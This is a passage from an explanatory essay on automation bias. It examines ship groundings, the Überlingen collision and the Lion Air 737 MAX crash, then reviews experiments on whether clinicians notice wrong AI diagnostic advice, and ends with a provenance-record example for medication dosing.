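To signal the change, the receiver chirped like a wristwatch for one second, and for the rest of the voyage it showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could also have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

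The main bridge display, a radar screen with a map of the planned route laid over it, did not change. The autopilot used the receiver's data to place the ship on the map. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had expected a failed receiver to send blanks or stop sending, so the autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions and kept the ship's symbol on the planned route.

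The autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the position from the GPS receiver by more than 200 metres. This check was useful while the GPS was working, but once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed. The ship also had a working Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land, but the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and did not compare the two.

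The officers made several checks, all of which seemed to confirm the position.

| Check | Why it was reassuring |
|---|---|
| The navigator compared GPS with Loran-C when the harbour pilot left | The GPS was still working, and the two agreed to within about a mile |
| The officers plotted a position on the chart every hour | They took the positions from the faulty receiver |
| The master looked at the chart and the radar map when he visited the bridge | Both depended on the same receiver |
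| The chief officer looked for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | A buoy-like target appeared on the radar where he expected it |
| The master asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy | The second officer said he had, which was untrue |

The radar target was a real object, but the chief officer identified it by its position on the map and could not see it in the glare of the setting sun. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles west-southwest of the one he wanted. The ship had drifted about as far in roughly the same direction, so this buoy would have appeared where he expected the other one.

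The chief officer also testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the GPS error grew steadily, it was already about 14 miles by 17:00, and the Loran-C receiver showed the ship's true position after the grounding.

After dark, the visual evidence became stronger. The lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were probably on radio towers on Nantucket and would not normally be visible from the traffic lanes. Later they reported blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing, and did not tell the master about the lights. He explained that he had reported seeing the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master took that report as an independent sighting, and said the two reported buoys were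 one reason he did not check the GPS or Loran-C himself.

Two other instruments could have exposed the error. A logging machine at the back of the bridge had been printing courses of 197° and 0° since the first afternoon, while the ship was steering about 336°. The depth alarm normally sounded when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for use in port. The ship crossed shoals shallow enough to trigger it at its normal setting. gCaptain's *ATSB preliminary report sheds light on research icebreaker's grounding off Heard Island* describes another ship, whose survey equipment was measuring the depth but not sending it to the electronic chart or its alarms.

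At about 22:20, the Royal Majesty veered, and the master ran to the bridge. He switched on the second radar at a longer range than the second officer had been using and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a sharp turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, their training and the design of the bridge system. It sent recommendations to the cruise line, the Coast Guard, the manufacturers and several standards bodies. The ship later had an additional receiver, which helps only if someone or something compares the two. A prominent label on the radar map, such as "estimated position", might have helped as much.

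The crew's experience may have made the failure harder to recognise. GPS reception had often been poor on earlier voyages, and the map would then jump around and an alarm would usually sound. The officers had learned to deal with that, but this time the map moved smoothly along the planned route.

### Rosco Poplar, 2022

Early on 4 May 2022, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of a reef in Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The marine pilot, a local expert who had boarded to guide the ship, had made 1,684 trips through the same passage. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported its investigation in *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar* (2024).

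The ship had three GPS units, but a switch let only one supply both electronic charts, both radars and the identification system, which broadcasts the ship's position to other ships and the shore. Between 02:18 and 02:35, that unit began giving false positions, probably because of an antenna fault. It kept reporting the same good accuracy figure, so no alarm sounded. The charts showed the ship on its planned track of 202°, but it was actually on a track of about 195°, towards the reef.

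The pilot had brought a portable unit with its own GPS, connected to a tablet. He plugged the unit into the ship's identification system and believed it was still using its own GPS to find the ship's position. But the positions recorded from his tablet match the ship's false ones. When he compared the tablet with the electronic charts, both were showing positions from the same GPS unit.

His company's rules required pilots to use the portable unit's own GPS, but its training presentation did not explain the settings, and he said he did not know he could change them. The software also had an optional alarm for when the GPS positions from the portable unit and the ship differed by more than 100 metres. By 02:52 they differed by about 1,000 metres, and the ATSB thinks the alarm might have alerted him if he had enabled it.

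At 03:01, the second mate checked the ship's position in a way that could not have revealed an error. He took the distance and direction of a lighthouse from the electronic chart and used them to plot the ship's position on the same chart. The chart had calculated both figures from the false position, so plotting them gave that position again. The ship was then about 1,300 metres from where the chart showed it. If he had measured the bearing by eye, as sailors do for a three-bearing fix, he would have had independent evidence.

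The radar screens did show a disagreement. Radar measures another ship's distance and direction directly. The identification system supplies the other ship's latitude and longitude, which the radar places on the screen using its own ship's GPS position. If that position is right, the two symbols for the other ship coincide. By 02:35, the symbols for Camellia Island, a ship ahead, had separated, and they kept moving apart as the position error grew.

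This gap was a residual, but nobody was using the radar to check the position. The second mate had just spent about 45 minutes entering the route into the two radars at the pilot's request. He and the master then noticed that the radar and the electronic charts showed different headings. They discussed this in Mandarin for about 20 minutes without telling the pilot, who did not ask what they were talking about. The master also saw a flashing white light move until it was almost straight ahead, but assumed it was not the beacon on the reef.

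The pilot meanwhile kept adjusting the heading. He thought a strong tide was pushing the ship sideways, which plausibly explained what he saw on the charts, although the predicted current was almost directly against the ship.

A navigation light shone white over safe water and red over unsafe water, and the ship had entered the red sector by about 02:56. The pilot noticed the red light only at 03:11 and ordered a turn. About a minute later the GPS signal disappeared and alarms sounded. When the signal returned, the ship's symbol jumped 1,704 metres to a spot beside the reef.

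The traffic service on shore was no more independent than the pilot's tablet, because it also followed the ship through the identification system. When the correct position appeared after an hour of smooth, false ones and set off a grounding alert, the operator thought the software had malfunctioned. The operator took about 23 minutes to confirm with the crew that the alert was real. The delay made no difference because the ship had already passed the reef, but it could matter in another case.

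Technicians replaced the old GPS units, as the ship's managers had already planned, and rewired the bridge so that different displays could use different units. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority detained the ship until its officers had retrained. The ATSB also criticised the Authority's system for assessing pilots, though it did not list this as a cause. In 490 assessments, no pilot had received an "unsatisfactory" mark for anything, and 12 of the 30 assessors had never recorded a deficiency.

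### Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet were flying towards the same point over southern Germany at the same height. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that gives the two crews coordinated commands. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, includes a timeline of the last minute.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
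|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews about the other aircraft |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the passenger jet to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the passenger jet to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The passenger jet is already starting down, and the cargo jet's crew obey within about two seconds |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:19 | The cargo crew report that they are descending, but the controller does not take this in |
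| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the passenger jet to climb faster, but it keeps descending |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The passenger crew knew about both orders, but the controller knew only about his own because TCAS did not transmit its commands to the ground. He had to rely on the crews to report them by radio, and the cargo crew's report overlapped with a call from a third aircraft.

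The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. Either plan would have worked by itself. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

| | Cargo jet stays level | Cargo jet descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Passenger jet descends** | Passenger jet passes below | Collision |
| **Passenger jet climbs** | Passenger jet passes above | Passenger jet passes above |

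A strong argument for following the command is that climbing was safe in both columns, so the passenger crew did not need to know what the cargo jet was doing. They had already spent more than a minute and a half discussing the other aircraft, which they could see on a small TCAS display, but this did not help them decide which order to obey.

The crew had no clear rule on whether to follow the controller or TCAS. Their flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, although it also told pilots to follow TCAS commands. International rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

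A copilot with no official duties on the flight did point out the conflict, saying that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. At 21:35:02, the pilot flying pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. The controller repeated his instruction a second later, and by 21:35:05 the pilot was pushing forward again.

Those three seconds are the best argument for sharing the command. If it had appeared on the controller's screen at 21:34:56, he would have had seven seconds to decide not to repeat his instruction. The crew might then have resolved their doubt and climbed. But that is not long for someone working alone at two workstations with an aircraft approaching another airport. Sharing the command also could not have prevented his first instruction, which he began before TCAS issued any command.

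Pilots can follow a TCAS command while the controller also sees it, as long as the controller does not treat it as a proposal to evaluate. Under international procedures, controllers already had to leave an aircraft's flight path alone once its pilot had reported a TCAS command. An automatic message would let them know about the command sooner.

An earlier warning from the control centre's software might have made TCAS unnecessary. The software normally compared flight paths and alerted the controller on his radar screen if two aircraft were going to come too close. It would have done so about two and a half minutes before the collision, but it was unavailable during maintenance work, and he did not know this. A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it. The main telephone system was also out of service, and the only other controller on the night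 shift was resting.

According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Swiss air traffic company accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that TCAS commands take priority over a controller's instructions.

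### Lion Air 610, 2018

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. The fault began in a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. The aircraft had one sensor on each side of its nose, and mechanics had replaced the left one the day before. The two sensors' readings differed by 21°, according to FlightGlobal's *Lion 737 Max crew not alerted to sensor misalignment*.

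The false angle affected a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too large. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that MCAS used only one of the sensors on any given flight. Pilots could counter this movement with switches on the control column, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

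The 737 MAX was also supposed to show pilots an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the readings from its angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10° for ten seconds. Boeing had intended the message to be standard, but the display software showed it only if the airline had also chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator, as about 20% of airlines had. Lion Air had not, so its pilots saw no message even though the conditions for it were met.

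Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, a few months after it began delivering the aircraft. It decided that the missing message did not affect safety and planned to fix the mistake in a 2020 software update. AINonline's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) reports that the company told the US aviation regulator only after the crash.

The message would not necessarily have saved the flight. It did not switch off MCAS, and its checklist contained no action for the crew. Boeing says in *737 MAX Updates* (2019) that its procedures and training relied on other indicators. Boeing had an obvious interest in playing down the omission, but the Indonesian report also describes the message as supplementary. With only two sensors, the message also could not have shown which one was wrong.

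The pilots already knew that something was wrong. Global News (2019) reports that air traffic control had heard about problems with the aircraft's altitude and airspeed. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate both, so one bad sensor can produce several symptoms. The missing message would have pointed more directly to the sensor, but it might also have been one more thing to read during an emergency.

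A message naming the angle-of-attack sensors could have been more useful the night before, when the same sensor caused trouble on the previous flight, which landed safely in Jakarta. The investigators found that the lack of a message contributed to an engineer's failure to fix the problem afterwards. Unlike the crew the next morning, he had time to investigate, and the message could have helped him work out where to start.

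After the crash, Boeing made the message work without the optional indicator. In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing described a larger change, which was to have MCAS activate only if both sensors agreed. MCAS would also push the nose down only once in response to a false angle, and pilots could always overcome it with the control column. The aircraft could then respond to a disagreement even if the pilots did not notice it.

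### What can accidents show?

The accident reports on the grounding and the near-grounding show that several screens can agree without being separate checks. They also show that experienced people can miss evidence in plain view, even when their own ship is at risk.

The reports cannot show how often such failures happen. Investigators rarely report on a voyage on which an officer notices "DR" on a small screen and switches to another receiver. The Royal Majesty's crew had handled GPS problems before, and those episodes are on record only because the ship later ran aground. If one type of display featured in ten accidents and another in five, the first might be more dangerous, or it might be twice as common.

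Hindsight also makes the clues look clearer than they were. A reader who knows about the reef naturally thinks the pilot should have noticed the red light sooner. But the investigators had months to compare recordings, while the pilot was navigating in the dark with a tablet that seemed to confirm his position.

Each case had several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented the outcome. The Überlingen collision might have been prevented by a second controller at his desk, the radar warning that was missing, a clearer rule or a shared command. Global News reports that investigators identified nine factors that combined to cause the Lion Air crash. It makes little sense to attribute a percentage of such an accident to the display.

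None of the four cases isolates the effect of a recommendation-only display. The officers on both ships had status displays and plenty of other evidence on the bridge and outside the window. MCAS moved part of the aircraft's tail without recommending anything to the pilots. The crew of the passenger jet over Überlingen had a traffic display as well as a recommendation, and they would have survived if they had followed the recommendation.

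The cases are better evidence about faulty inputs and missing comparisons than about the effect of the display. To find out how much the display matters, researchers could give the same false position to many crews in a ship simulator. Some crews would see only a recommended heading, some would also see the position, and some would see the disagreement between two receivers. The researchers could then count how many crews in each group noticed the error before their ship reached a reef.

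## Whether clinicians notice when an AI adviser is wrong

Researchers who study medical AI can choose the errors in advance, show them to dozens of clinicians and count how many go unnoticed, whereas accident investigators usually learn about a faulty display only after it has misled somebody. In most of these experiments, the AI is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the results are better evidence of how clinicians respond to errors than of how many patients are harmed.

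### An adviser that kept getting worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with an AI label and two graphs of the sound, and participants could replay it as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its labels were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the graphs also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

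Half of the participants saw the label before they heard the recording. The others classified the sound first, then saw the label and could change their answer. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves. Their first answers also showed how well they did without help.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Their unaided first answers did not get significantly worse, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall. In the first block, participants would have scored higher by copying the AI. From the second block onwards, they did worse with the AI than without it.

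Every label in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants' final accuracy in that block equals the share of labels they rejected. On average, they overruled the AI in nearly six of the last ten cases. Yet only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) said afterwards, without prompting, that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. People can evidently reject wrong answers repeatedly without concluding that the system is failing, and a doctor who does not draw that conclusion has no reason to report a failure.

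Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the label first. It is less clear that judging first did any harm, because by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Judging first may work better in other tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

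Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience made no difference to the results, but a group of 11 is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, and in the last one the labels and the graphs went wrong together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The paper doesn't mention telling participants which answers were correct. Without that feedback, they could discover the AI's decline only by noticing how often they disagreed with it.

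### What a run of disagreements reveals

Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly by herself, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

- The AI is right and the doctor is wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192
- The doctor is right and the AI is wrong: 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032

Given what she has been told, the clinician should think the AI is six times as likely as she is to be right in any single disagreement, so it is sensible for her to defer to it.

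But by the same figures, a doctor and an AI as good as advertised should disagree on only about 22% of recordings, or two in ten. The chance that they would disagree on eight or more in ten is less than one in 5,000. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree on about eight in ten. A doctor who kept count would then have strong evidence of a problem, while one who considered each recording separately might defer to the AI every time.

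The count would show her that something was wrong, but not what or where. Participants in the experiment seem to have doubted themselves. The group that judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, though those answers were no less accurate, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgment. Learning the correct diagnosis in even a few cases could have shown them whether they or the AI were wrong.

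### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

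The labels made no difference to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

The table shows the average treatment rates and ratings, and the number of recoveries an average physician would have seen at the programmed rates.

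| Drug and label | Patients treated | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 26.8 of 30 | 18.8 of 26.8 | 0.6 of 3.2 | 69.5 |
| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 16.7 of 30 | 11.7 of 16.7 | 2.7 of 13.3 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 23.5 of 30 | 16.4 of 23.5 | 4.6 of 6.5 | 67.6 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 11.0 of 30 | 7.7 of 11.0 | 13.3 of 19.0 | 47.2 |

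With the working drug, the average physician saw about 19 recoveries among the "highly sensitive" patients and 14 among the others. The difference arose only because the physician had treated more of the first group, though it seems to confirm the AI's labels. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which were 70% under both labels. About 13 "less sensitive" patients went without the drug, and six or seven of them would have recovered with it.

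Each physician had too few results to prove the labels wrong. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance. But across physicians, chance differences would favor each group equally often, so they cannot explain why the average ratings differed by about 20 points.

The AI probably did not cause all of the overrating. Physicians gave the useless drug a rating of 47.2 even for patients labelled as responding poorly to it. People tend to overrate a treatment when most patients get better anyway, and neither experiment had a group without labels to show how much overrating would have occurred without the AI. The clearest evidence of the AI's influence is the difference in ratings between the two labels.

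Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. In a hospital, they would know more about each patient but would rarely see 60 outcomes in a row, each right after the decision.

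### Pathologists and an uneven assistant

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used an AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimate and the cells it had detected shown to them. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made many errors on the rest, because some came from different collections than its training images.

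Despite this, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.29 to 12.23 when they had ten seconds. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 decisions, or about 7%, however, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In 29 decisions, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

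The experts' final answers gave almost equal weight to their own first estimate and the AI's, which can explain both results. If the true figure is 30% and the expert estimates 20% while the AI estimates 44%, the midpoint is 32%, which is closer than either estimate. But if the true figure is 20% and the expert estimates it correctly while the AI estimates 40%, the midpoint is 30%, and a sample unfit for the test seems suitable. An unreliable adviser can therefore improve estimates on average while causing new errors near a threshold.

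The ten-second limit raised the average error in these harmful reversals from 19.42 to 27.79 points but did not make them more common. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had little to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week might estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task alone to show how often this happens. The AI round always came second, so practice may also account for part of the improvement.

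Clinicians have fewer errors to follow when an AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In only 12 of those 120 (10%) did the researchers judge that a pathologist had made the diagnosis worse by adopting the wrong prediction. Over the whole trial, diagnoses improved more often than they worsened.

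### Advice from language models

A language model can give a diagnosis and argue fluently for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice when such advice was wrong. The 44 participants, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

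Across six cases, physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in three of the cases. If the whole difference came from those three cases, it was about 23 percentage points on them. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so.

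Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training helps. It shows only that trained physicians were still susceptible to flawed advice. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. Physicians given flawed advice did worse than those given good advice, but they may have done as well as they would have with no advice.

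A warning about a particular recommendation may work better than a general lesson. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Because they saw both aids, the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the traffic light.

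Language models can clearly help physicians when the errors in the advice are the model's own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's assistance, and helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. The physicians rejected 92% of wrong advice that came without a supporting citation but only 35% of wrong advice that came with one. Citations also made them more willing to accept correct advice. The wrong advice that came with citations may have been more plausible to begin with, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

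Physicians can also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on complex cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. Physicians who ignore the AI avoid its errors but get no benefit from it.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories with help from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

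| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists could see the mammogram throughout, so access to the evidence did not prevent these errors.

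The table may exaggerate the harm because it compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. If radiologists working alone would have rated only 60% of these mammograms correctly, for example, part of each drop would reflect the missing benefit of good advice. The problem may not be specific to machines, either. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

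In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms on which it had raised false alarms.

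When the AI was on, the readers' median sensitivity for the cancers it had missed fell from 71% to 39%. The readers' misses are omission errors. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these cases.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On the normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. These images were difficult to read even without the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one on which the AI had made three marks, with suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something for further examination when they worked alone, and two did so with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Readers can also inspect and dismiss a wrong mark more easily than they can notice a missing one, because nothing draws their attention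 to the place where the AI has failed.

### The Swedish screening trial

AI would be dangerous if it had the same effect in ordinary screening as it had on Taib's missed cancers. The best evidence that it can help comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes two functions of the AI in the trial. It first sorted the mammograms by risk, with one radiologist reading those at low or intermediate risk and two reading those at high risk. It also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. According to Sánchez, this kind of support flags a specific place in the image rather than offering a diagnosis, so a radiologist can easily check it by looking there. Clinicians still made the final decisions.

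*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

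The 80.5% sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, which are detected between screenings. Applied to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). The fall in interval cancers could be chance. Even without that fall, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%, so most of the improvement came from cancers that would probably not have been detected before the next screening. Finding these early may save lives, but some might never have made the woman ill. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

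It also did not test whether radiologists notice the AI's mistakes. If the AI gives a cancer a low risk score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and the AI may not have marked the tumour. The procedure therefore has the fewest human checks in the cases where an AI omission is most likely to mislead people. Any cancers missed this way were outweighed by the extra cancers found elsewhere, at least in number.

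Taib's figures show how this can happen. Suppose the AI misses a share m of all cancers, and radiologists' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the experiment. To break even, their sensitivity on the other cancers has to rise by

32 × m / (1 − m) percentage points

In Taib's test set, the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%), so the readers would have needed a gain of about 17 points. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points is enough. Whether radiologists do harm or good can therefore depend on how many cancers the AI misses, even if they are equally complacent.

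### Which conditions separate harm from benefit

How often the advice is wrong (m) is part of the answer. In the experiments with the most alarming results, the advice was wrong in 30% to 100% of the critical cases, compared with 2.3% in the lung pathology trial. Which cases the AI gets wrong also matters, because wrong advice does the most harm where people would have been right on their own. An AI is most useful when it is right about the cases that clinicians find hard.

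Sánchez proposes that the form of the advice also matters, because a mark on an image is easier to check than a diagnosis. The contrast between the Swedish trial and the trials with language models is consistent with this, but nobody has tested it directly, and those trials differ in many other ways. People can still accept wrong advice when it is easy to check. Schlicker's participants could replay every heart sound, yet they accepted about four in ten of the wrong labels in the last block.

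The remaining human checks have to be able to catch what the AI misses. In Sweden, one radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second still read the high-risk ones. A clinician who reads only what the AI has flagged could dismiss false alarms but would not see the cancers it had overlooked.

Even good checks on individual patients may not reveal that a system is failing, because each clinician sees only a few of its results. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors who received those alerts had treated many of the same patients, but the model's poor performance became clear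 only when researchers counted its errors across all of them.

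## Showing where a recommendation comes from

In most of the medical experiments, the AI misread sound patient data, but in the dosing example, the software calculated correctly from a wrong weight. Such an error may be easier to find by asking where the weight came from than by questioning the dose. Provenance is the record of where an output came from, including which inputs produced it, when, in what mode and through what processing.

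### Six things to know about an input

A weight can pass through several devices before it becomes a dose on a nurse's tablet. In the dosing example, the steps might be:

1. A scale set to pounds weighs the patient at 07:50 and shows a steady 154.
2. An assistant types 154 into the patient's record at 08:05, and the form adds "kg".
3. The calculator reads "154 kg" from the record at 09:00 and applies the current dosing rule.
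4. The tablet receives "15.4 mg" and displays it.

Anyone standing at the scale could see the unit, the time and the device, but none of this information reaches the tablet. The six items in the table are a reasonable minimum, because each can expose a fault that the other five cannot.

| Item | What it tells the nurse | Where it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether a scale sent the weight or a person typed it | The record keeps both kinds of entry in the same field |
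| Time of measurement | How old the weight is | The record saves only the time of typing |
| Operating mode | Whether the scale was set to pounds or kilograms | Someone copies the digits without the unit |
| Validity | Whether the reading had settled | The next program ignores the warning, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot did |
| Substituted or missing values | Whether the weight is the patient's own or a standard figure | The calculator fills a blank without recording that it did so |
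| Processing version | Which software and dosing rule produced the dose | The tablet receives only the result |

A weight taken from the right scale ten minutes ago can still be in pounds instead of kilograms, and a weight in kilograms can date from last year. On the Rosco Poplar, a label showing the source might have been enough for the pilot to see that his tablet was using the ship's GPS instead of his own.

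Provenance does not expose every faulty input. If a broken scale shows 154 kg for a woman of 70 kg, all six items may look normal. Staff would have to check the reading against another scale or the woman herself.

### A provenance record for the dose

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, has a general model for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) uses three basic types:

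- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a weight reading or a recommended dose.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Typing a weight into a record is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

W3C also defines a notation for writing the records down. A short record for the dosing example could look like this:

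```
entity(reading, [ex:value="154", ex:unit="lb", ex:device="scale 3", ex:valid="yes"])
entity(weight,  [ex:value="154", ex:unit="kg", ex:substituted="no"])   // <-- THE ERROR
entity(dose,    [ex:value="15.4", ex:unit="mg"])
entity(rule,    [prov:type='prov:Plan', ex:text="0.1 mg per kg"])

agent(assistant,  [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(calculator, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:version="4.2"])

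activity(typing)
activity(calculation)
wasAssociatedWith(typing, assistant, -)
wasAssociatedWith(calculation, calculator, rule)

wasGeneratedBy(reading, -, 2026-12-01T07:50:00)
used(typing, reading, 2026-12-01T08:05:00)
wasGeneratedBy(weight, typing, 2026-12-01T08:05:10)
used(calculation, weight, 2026-12-01T09:00:00)
wasGeneratedBy(dose, calculation, 2026-12-01T09:00:01)
wasDerivedFrom(dose, weight)
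```

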